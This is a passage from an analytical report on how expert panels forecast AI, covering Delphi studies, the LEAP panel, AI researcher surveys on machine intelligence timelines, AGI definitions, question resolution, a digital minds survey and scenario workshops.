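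The scores are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Only six people rated the combined methods for importance, and at least three of them must have given a 5. If one of those three had given a 2, the mean would have dropped to 4.02 and the method would have fallen from first place to fifth. Participants also scored the lists only once, so the study never reached the stage where people see the group's scores and reconsider their own. The study is better evidence of what a dozen specialists were thinking about in 2020 than of which methods work.

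The study by Saeri and colleagues was much larger. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds on 24 AI risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's news report *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The researchers asked each expert to rate the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, which avoids the noise from pooling everyone's answers to every question.

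One question went to the whole panel, asking which three risks worried them most. The answers differed from the specialists' severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's worries but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale may have missed what people fear about overreliance. The scale measured deaths, money lost and damage to institutions, none of which reflects a gradual loss of skill well.

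The researchers also measured how much the experts agreed about the vulnerability of various groups, such as AI users and AI developers, to each risk. They recorded a consensus when 90% of the ratings lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was 5, or "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was 3. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. This is partly a result of the arithmetic, since a median of 5 requires about half the panel to have chosen the top score, while a median of 3 can come either from agreement or from a panel split between 1 and 5. Still, the disagreement in the middle of the scale shows that three rounds of feedback did not bring everyone to the same answer.

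### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose forecasts on disease, happiness and government restrictions came up in the last section. The institute asks the same people new questions about once a month, instead of taking one set of questions through several rounds. The panel began in June 2025, and the institute plans to continue it for at least three years.

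The institute looked for people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew computer scientists from the most-cited authors and the top-rated papers at leading conferences. Its economists were highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. For industry it chose contributors to leading models and staff at heavily funded AI companies, and for policy it chose research staff at institutions prominent in AI debates. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The following numbers come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the paper that describes the design, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

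| Field | On the recruitment list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The full panel has 339 experts. The additional experts were probably recommended by other invitees, since the institute asked for suggestions and invited 172 more people that way. The institute then sorted the experts by current employer, which gave 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Superforecasters were far easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 invited took part. About 1,400 members of the public also answer, and the institute weights their responses to match the US population.

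Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half that, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes, earning about $227 an hour, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, earning about $56 an hour. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for stating what they believe. Earlier surveys of AI experts mostly paid a flat fee or nothing, so respondents lost no money by using the survey to make a point.

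Each survey has five or six questions, which come from academic papers, prediction websites, public statements by AI leaders, an academic advisory board and the panellists themselves. The topics follow the chain described at the start and also cover what goes into AI, such as money and electricity. Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a range, such as the values that the panellist thinks the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, some questions start as free text. In one survey the institute asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations. The next survey took the most common answers and asked what share of the experts would still consider each a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

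Most questions come with background data, which can be wrong. When LEAP asked what share of US working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, it told panellists that the current share was 2%. The researchers behind that figure later revised their work, and the institute now uses 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%, which is nine times the original figure but only about four times the revised one. Anyone who forecast by multiplying the current share would have given a different answer with the revised figure. Because all the panellists saw the same 2%, the error could have shifted the forecasts of experts in every field together.

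Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, most of them from the public, and the experts' explanations averaged 92 words. On self-driving taxis, for example, panellists who expected rapid growth pointed out that the operator Waymo was more than doubling its service each year. Sceptics replied that success in Phoenix or Miami did not carry over easily to New York or Boston, because each region needs its own adjustments. In its summaries, the institute sorts these arguments by whether the writer's forecast was high or low and seldom mentions the writer's field, so it is hard to tell whether the economists drew on economics in their answers.

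LEAP panellists can compare their forecasts with those of others when the institute publishes the results, but they do not immediately answer again. The first repeated question came nine months later and was about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) tracked the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Delphi studies aim for this kind of convergence, but AI also changed considerably between the two rounds, and the design cannot show whether panellists learned from one another or read the same news.

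### Do the fields agree?

Experts from the panel's four fields gave much the same forecasts. The institute compared every pair of fields on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The institute calls this similar to what chance would produce, and it questions the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are enthusiastic.

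Chance alone would give about 20 significant results out of 408. The 32 found would be rather unlikely if the comparisons were independent, but they are not. The same people forecast the same quantity for several dates, so one optimistic group of economists could produce a cluster of significant results. The count is compatible with no real differences between groups and with a few.

Small groups could also hide a difference between fields. Cliff's delta measures the gap between two groups as the chance that a random member of the first gives a higher answer than a random member of the second, minus the chance of the reverse. On self-driving taxis, the gap between LEAP's experts and the public was 0.26, with the median expert forecasting 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and the median member of the public 12%. With 70 people in each group, about the number of economists on the panel,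 a standard test would miss a gap that size roughly a quarter of the time. But if the fields routinely differed that much, about three-quarters of the 408 comparisons would have been significant instead of 8%. This rules out large, general differences between the four groups, so the panellists do agree across fields.

The institute estimates that about half the variation in expert forecasts comes from disagreement between individual experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts disagree within every field, which fits the earlier finding that people with similar training reach very different conclusions about AI.

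It also fits what Sarma and colleagues suggest in the RAND review, that computer scientists and economists often seem to disagree because they are forecasting different events. In LEAP, both groups forecast the same event with the same resolution criteria and background data, and most of the disagreement disappears.

How the institute chose its experts probably explains some of the agreement too. Many of the economists were chosen because they study AI or go to conferences about it, and an economist who thinks AI is a passing fashion is less likely to have written a much-cited paper on it. Sorting experts by employer blurs the fields further, because a prominent computer scientist who joins an AI company is counted in the industry group. The industry staff for whom the institute has citation data have a median of 9,100 academic citations, against 7,100 for the computer scientists. Comparing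 those two groups means comparing workplaces more than disciplines. Policy institutes may also employ people with any training.

People who accept an invitation also differ from those who ignore it. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. By the institute's deliberately broad definition, 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered had ties to the movement. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for this, and its main results hardly changed.

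That is reassuring about the headline figures, but weighting counts each lab employee who answered as two or more people, which assumes that they think like those who did not answer. It can't recover the opinions of colleagues who were too busy or too constrained by their employers to reply. The significance tests between fields used unweighted answers anyway.

Groups that the institute recruited in other ways disagreed more with the experts. In the first three surveys, superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% of the comparable forecasts and more on 4%. The median superforecaster expected self-driving taxis to provide 8% of trips in 2030, less than half the experts' figure. Drug discovery was an exception. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. The public expected less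 progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts.

The panelists were chosen for their knowledge of AI, so they may agree about it because they have read the same papers. Inviting economists at random, including those who have never written about AI, would test whether economists in general also match the computer scientists. Until someone does that, the finding applies only to economists who study AI.

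Agreement on shared questions is also weak evidence about what a field can add. LEAP puts every question to everyone, so the expert forecast on a legal question is the median answer of all the experts, most of whom know no more law than the average well-read person. The argument for mixing disciplines was that a lawyer would estimate the legal link in the chain. LEAP does not test this, because it has no legal group and does not give specialists' answers extra weight on their own subjects.

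### How much the design matters

Two large panels have given probabilities for similar events, and their answers are hard to reconcile. In the Delphi study, the experts gave an average 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks using AI would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if policy continued as usual. They gave at least a 10% chance to 18 of the study's 24 risks.

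The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. If such an event did happen, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that year. LEAP's threshold should be much easier to meet than the Delphi panel's, since 50 deaths are enough and any kind of AI-driven event counts. Yet 16% is lower than the probability the Delphi panel gave to a single category of risk.

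The definitions differ somewhat, since the Delphi scale also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The design of the panels probably explains more of the gap. The Delphi study reported means and LEAP reports medians, and a few alarmed experts can raise a mean a long way. If nine people say 5% and one says 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 12.5%. The Delphi experts also rated only the risks they knew. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but it may bias the estimates upward because people tend to specialise in risks that worry them. LEAP pays for accuracy. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, which seems the right way to read them.

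### Panels appointed by governments

Governments have also set up expert panels, which work quite differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, created an Expert Group on AI Futures. Its three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer science professor, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official, so it had the mix of loyalties that the Delphi method was meant to handle. Members first brainstormed about AI's possible effects. The group then surveyed its members on 131 items and also worked on scenarios of how AI might develop. The OECD's November 2024 report narrowed this work down to ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits included faster scientific progress, and the risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks and concentrated power.

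The first two steps resemble the ecologists' horizon scan and also lead to a list without probabilities or dates, so nobody will be able to say in 2035 whether the OECD group was right. Its list would still be a good source of questions for a forecasting panel.

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, has more than a hundred contributors, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About thirty countries and several international bodies nominate members of its advisory panel, but the writers control the text. The report summarises published research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. It considers the possibilities that progress will slow, continue or speed up through 2030, but gives no probabilities of its own.

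The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and their selection must take account of geographical balance. The panel is to assess existing research and produce a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. Its mandate neither requires nor forbids forecasts.

Summaries have some advantages over forecasts. They can explain evidence at length, and officials from rival governments can more easily accept a statement that researchers disagree than a 30% chance of something that embarrasses one of them. But appointed panels can also use probabilities. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. A panel on AI would have to rely more on judgement than climate scientists, who have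 physical models and long records, but it could still define such terms for its readers.

### Who is missing

LEAP's four categories leave out most of the disciplines discussed in the last section, including philosophy, history, ecology and law. A few people from these fields may sit among the policy experts, since one of the organisations represented works on AI and law. The gap may have mattered in June 2026, when the institute's summary of the panellists' reasons left out the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic days later. A specialist in trade law would at least have known that the government had this power.

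Leaving out a discipline can also affect the questions. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues included a risk that AI systems themselves might be harmed, but its severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems or animals. The researchers told participants to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Participants found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view on whether it mattered. The researchers left these results out of their main charts. A philosopher who works on moral status would probably have spotted the problem before the first round, and an ecologist might have asked why animals were missing.

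Two-thirds of the experts who answered LEAP's first survey also live in North America, and 78% are men, close to the proportion among those invited. Most of the questions about adoption concern the United States, so those on topics like American ride-hailing may need few experts from other countries. Forecasts of global deaths from tuberculosis or malaria need them more, because people who run clinics in the affected countries would know more about the obstacles there. The Delphi panel draws on 37 countries, which is better but still fewer than one in five of the world's states.

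Panels also lose members over time. The number of experts who completed LEAP's surveys fell by 23% from the first to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. A long-running panel needs members to stay for years, and those who do may be unusually interested in AI or unusually patient.

### Who pays, and who gains

Funders of these panels tend to have a stake in the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the LEAP panel, under the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy has long been the largest funder associated with Effective Altruism, a movement whose supporters answered LEAP's invitations at twice the expected rate. This does not show that the results favour the funder's views. LEAP's experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of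 AI companies do, and a funder worried about imminent dangers might have preferred forecasts of faster progress. The grant may influence the institute's questions more than the panellists' answers.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the 2026 Delphi study and reviewed its design, and IDM reports that two of the bank's staff sat on the panel. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the collection or analysis of the data. The findings would suit a bank, since the panel assigned most of the responsibility for AI's risks to developers and governments and little to the organisations and people who use AI. But two people out of 272 can barely change a median, and most of the other 270 had no connection with the bank.

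Many panellists are also named as co-authors of the study. This is a sensible way to reward busy people, and their individual ratings stay anonymous, but it gives them a reason to want the study to be noticed. Some also work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. Only the core researchers, who declared no such interests, designed the study and analysed the results.

Conflicts of interest can arise even among the superforecasters, whose reputation rests on past accuracy rather than any view of AI. The institute recruits them through Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts. In February 2026 the institute reported their views on when AI would outdo them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made them sound more "bullish" about AI than the full report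 did. The company argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. It may well be right, but it would lose business if AI alone forecast better. The superforecasters also had a stake, since they were predicting when AI could replace them.

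## The question: agreeing on what is being forecast

LEAP's economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts once they had the same question with the same resolution criteria. Such a question is hard to write because a small change in wording can move the answer by decades, even among people from a single field, as a long-running survey of AI researchers shows.

### Every task or every job

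In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions came with instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt.

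The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later.

The order of those dates makes little sense. A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can also do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and a consistent forecaster would give it at least as high a probability by any given year. Each respondent may have been consistent, because different people answered the two questions. But the researchers divided the sample at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

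Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap between the two forecasts. They point out that only the machine intelligence question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who feared a war or a collapse in funding would have allowed for it only when forecasting full automation. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the forecasts give a 10% chance of machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation only by 2037, and a disruption has little time to happen in the four years to 2027.

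The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will take "every occupation" literally. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such reminder, and may have considered only the tasks that came to mind.

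The word "occupation" may also suggest employers, licences and customers, whatever the instructions say about feasibility. All of these respondents were AI researchers, so the gap arose within one discipline. Engineers tend to think in tasks, because they can test a system on a task, while economists usually count jobs. On a mixed panel, the two could seem to disagree by decades while believing the same thing.

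Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists four rounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The group ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap in years |
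|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed, but the researchers still cannot explain it. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task came one year closer while the date for every occupation moved 28 years further away, so whether AI researchers became more or less optimistic depends on which question they were asked.

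All of these figures are now dated. The 1,580 people in the 2024 analysis answered before the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. Only about 10% of the researchers invited had replied. Portfolio reports that the survey team also thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds researchers to invite.

Even with a fixed definition, the forecast depends on how the question is asked. In 2023 half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined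 forecast between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Grace and colleagues cite an even more extreme case from a 2023 study of existential risk. College graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so they may be harder to sway, but nobody has shown that their estimates don't also depend on how the question is asked.

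Definitions can also change when one author summarises another. Sarma and colleagues mention the 69-year gap in their RAND review, but they describe high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey's definition is much harder to meet, because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader who relied on the review would find nothing odd about a long gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation.

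### A definition in clauses

The questions about every task and every occupation each define what is being forecast in a sentence or two. In the eighth round of LEAP, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more detailed definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

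The words "commercially available" exclude a model that exists only inside the company that built it. This suits economists and regulators, who care about what customers can use, more than engineers, who may date AGI from the first successful test. The wording is unclear about restricted releases, which became familiar in 2026. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, and panellists could reasonably disagree about whether it was a commercial product.

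The 90th-percentile threshold draws on the work of people who measure skill. In accounting, for example, the system has to beat someone who is better than nine in ten accountants. The threshold is fixed at 2025 performance because workers may improve by using AI, and a threshold that rose with them might never be met, however good the systems became. A fixed threshold also helps economists, who choose a base year for a price index for much the same reason.

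The phrase "every primarily non-physical occupation" is the strictest part of the definition. A system that surpassed the best professionals in several hundred occupations but failed at family mediation would not qualify. Labour statisticians keep the lists of occupations that give the phrase a practical meaning.

Engineers can work with a definition of AGI as a system that can do 90% of tasks, since they can list the tasks and test a system on them. An economist would see a possible bottleneck in the other 10%, because AGI by this definition could arrive while every office still needed staff.

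The cost limit is an economic clause too, but a generous one. Few employers would pay five times the normal wage for the same work unless they needed it done very fast or could not find staff. The limit excludes systems that succeed only at very high cost. If running costs halved every year, a system at the limit would cost the same as a human worker in a little over two years.

The definition of AGI doesn't cover whether the law allows a machine to do the work, so a lawyer has little to add to this forecast. It also doesn't mention understanding or consciousness, so even a philosopher who agrees with Searle could accept that AGI had arrived.

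The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

The year 2050 is the halfway date only if AGI arrives at all, so it does not mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the 80% chance that AGI ever arrives by 50% gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the published dates. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but the date is clearly later than 2050.

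The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. That target is harder than LEAP's in most respects, because it includes physical work, allows no missed tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's does set a higher human standard, and it also requires a product on sale and acceptance by a majority of panellists. The panels also differ. Still, LEAP's easier target has the later date, which is the opposite of what one would expect. A likely reason is the one suggested for full automation, that a definition mentioning every occupation reminds people of the difficult ones.

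The institute itself used two definitions. A footnote in its article describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Compared with the other definition, this one raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human performance, and drops the cost limit and the need to succeed in every occupation.

Forecasters seem to give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, whose answers appear in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said that it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll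 was small, and AI had improved since the LEAP round in the spring, so the definition may not account for the whole difference. Still, a person can believe that today's systems do "a wide range" of tasks, but not that they can do "every occupation".

### Four ways to settle a question

Someone still has to decide whether the event happened. Organisers can rely on a measurement, name a judge, hold a vote later, or ask forecasters to predict what other experts will say instead of predicting the event.

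Questions about a measurement leave the least room for argument over what is being forecast. METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI systems, which is the length of software task a system completes at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. LEAP asked when a system would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The median expert also forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the time horizon of a preview of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened while the survey was still open.

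The result is easy to check but narrow, because success on software tasks is weak evidence of skill at family mediation. The test can also change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP question about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast that the best system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The experts had clearly expected too little, but the test's makers keep changing the problems, and an equally good system could score lower on a later set. Resolution criteria for such a test have to name the set of problems as well as the score.

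A named judge can be a publisher of statistics. LEAP's question on private investment in AI was about the figure that the website Our World in Data will report for 2030, so forecasters have to predict how the website will measure investment as well as how much is invested. Where no such publisher exists, the organiser often becomes the judge, as when the institute ruled that the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models was not a restriction on a release. This is a problem if the question turns out to be badly worded and the organiser is also responsible for the wording.

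Panellists will settle LEAP's AGI question by vote. This suits a definition with several clauses that no single test covers, and it lets panellists weigh evidence that nobody foresaw. But the institute has committed to only three years of the panel, and nobody knows who will be on it in 2050, if it still exists. A panellist forecasting for that date has to predict how strictly the voters will read "every", as well as how the technology will develop.

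An organiser who asks experts to predict other experts' present opinions can score the answers as soon as the survey closes. The results can also reveal that a field misjudges what its own members think. The drawback is that the person who knows her colleagues best will give the best answers, and she may know little about AI.

### When a share became a probability

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, wrongly presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and surpasses any human software engineer. Panellists estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and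 both the report and the launch post gave these figures as the chances of the scenarios happening.

Vote shares and probabilities can differ greatly. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist could feel certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

To convert a panellist's expected share into her probability of rapid progress, we need to know what share she expects in each case. Suppose she thinks 80% of the panel will report rapid progress if it happens, and 10% will if it doesn't. If *p* is her probability of rapid progress, the share she expects on average is 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). If that equals 23%, *p* is about 19%. If she expects a more confused panel, with shares of 60% and 20%, the same 23% implies that *p* is only 7.5%. The institute had not asked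 for these expected shares, so nobody can recover the panellists' probabilities from their answers.

A reader worked this out by comparing the question in the report's appendix with the results in its main text, and published the comparison in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Over the following days, the reader added further findings, including that the launch post had the same problem. The reader had already noticed a separate omission, that voters were to choose whichever scenario matched best, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that all of the rapid scenario had come true. A second reader confirmed the confusion between shares and probabilities and published a fuller explanation.

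The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote both texts to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. After the correction, an automatically generated summary in the comments under the launch post still described the 23% as a probability. The mistake would have been much harder to find if the institute had not printed its questions in full.

Asking for a share was reasonable in itself, because in 2030 the institute can compare each forecast share with the actual one, which gives it more to score than a single yes or no. The later AGI question combines a vote with a real probability by asking panellists for the chance that more than half the panel would agree.

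### Minds that no test can detect

All of these methods assume that somebody will eventually be able to tell what happened. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about an event that nobody may ever be able to confirm. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. An AI system or a detailed simulation of a human brain could qualify, but a system that reasoned brilliantly and felt nothing would not.

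The survey had 67 respondents and ran in February and March 2025. Eighteen were digital minds researchers, 18 worked on AI research or policy, seven were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academic specialists. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

Caviola and Saad added assumptions so that everyone had the same thing in mind. Participants were told to count only systems whose capacity for welfare (how well or badly their lives can go) is at least roughly that of a typical human. This avoided arguments about huge numbers of systems with very faint experiences. They were also told to ignore minds created by aliens or by anyone who might be simulating our universe. For some questions, though not those about whether and when digital minds would arrive, they had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system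 built by 2040. Caviola and Saad also looked for a rule for counting minds, for cases such as a thousand running copies of one program, but found none they considered suitable.

The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that a digital mind would exist was 4.5% for the end of 2025, 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for the end of the century. Many participants said they had allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds from ever arriving, which lowers the later figures most.

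Caviola and Saad recruited largely through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI organisations, and they say their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The bias could be large, since someone who thinks the idea is confused has little reason to fill in a long survey about it. But they cite a larger and more representative survey in which the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2050 among both AI researchers and the US public. So the date may not depend much on their recruitment, though the agreement could also mean that people choose round numbers when they have little evidence.

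They also asked participants to predict their own group's median answer for 2040, and based participants' pay partly on accuracy on such questions.

| Group | Participants | Median probability of a digital mind by 2040 | Average prediction of that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
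| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

Unlike LEAP's four fields, these groups gave quite different answers. The 15% figure is uncertain because it comes from seven forecasters, and people who chose to specialise in digital minds were likely to take them seriously already. But a field's habits can also affect answers to this question more than answers about taxis or working hours, because there are no data that would bring forecasts closer together. The AI experts underestimated their own group by 18 points, perhaps because people who expect digital minds soon are reluctant to say so at work.

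A few replies challenged the question itself. One objection was that there may be no fact of the matter about whether digital minds are possible, or that the concept is defective. Someone who holds this view cannot honestly answer 50%, since that would suggest there is something to be uncertain about. Another objection was that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature.

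The forecast for 2025 has already come due, but nobody can score it. Asking the systems would not help, because participants expected that some AI systems without experience would claim to have it and that some digital minds would deny it. A vote of experts would show only what experts believe. Brier's method for keeping forecasters honest also fails here, because it cannot penalize an exaggerated answer without a known outcome.

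A probability can still express how strongly someone believes a claim she cannot check, and it can guide a decision, such as how much a company should spend on precautions in case its systems can suffer. Such probabilities should at least be consistent. The probability that digital minds will exist should not exceed the probability that they are possible, and the medians, 73% and 90% respectively, meet this requirement.

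It also helps to separate out the part of a forecast that someone could check. Suppose a philosopher gives 40% to the theory that a certain kind of information processing is enough for experience, and 60% to theories on which experience requires living tissue. An engineer gives a 50% chance that somebody will build a system with that processing by 2030. Together these estimates imply a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030, the same as the survey's median. In 2030, other engineers could examine the systems then in use and settle the engineer's part. If they found the processing, the probability would rise to 40% and stay there until somebody came up with a better argument about consciousness.

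## The scenario: workshops and role-play exercises

In scenario work, the organiser describes a possible future and asks participants to take it as given, whether or not they believe it will happen, and to say what would follow from it or what they would do. An expert answering a well-written forecasting question instead estimates how likely an event is. An economist who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 may know a great deal about how it would affect wages, but her wage forecasts for 2030 will barely reflect that knowledge, because they mostly describe the 95% of cases in which it does not arrive.

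The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which British officials wrote in 2023, starts from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The office later explained that its staff took two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations. They removed the combinations whose parts did not fit together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. Because the experts voted for variety, their selection doesn't imply that each scenario has a one-in-five chance of happening. The office also left out any action by the British government so that officials could try out their own proposals.

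### Threshold 2030

Thirty economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024 for the Threshold 2030 conference. The research group Convergence Analysis hosted it with Metaculus. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, funded it. The organisers described three levels of AI for 2030 and asked attendees to set aside their own expectations (Cheng, Bullock et al., 2025, *Conference Report*). In Scenario 1, AI systems are stronger versions of the chatbots of 2024 and still act mainly on instruction. In Scenario 2, they beat people at 95% of well-defined tasks but do badly at combining tasks and dealing with people, so they need supervision. In Scenario 3, they surpass people at all mental work and can replace workers in nearly any job.

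On the first day, each attendee wrote out what the economy, the law and daily life would look like at each level, an exercise known as worldbuilding. Together they wrote more than 100 pages. For Scenario 1, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative work. For Scenario 3, they described unemployment as high as 40%, with governments paying everyone a basic income and AI drafting much of the political agenda. They thought the law might move from treating AI as a tool to giving some systems a limited legal status like a company's.

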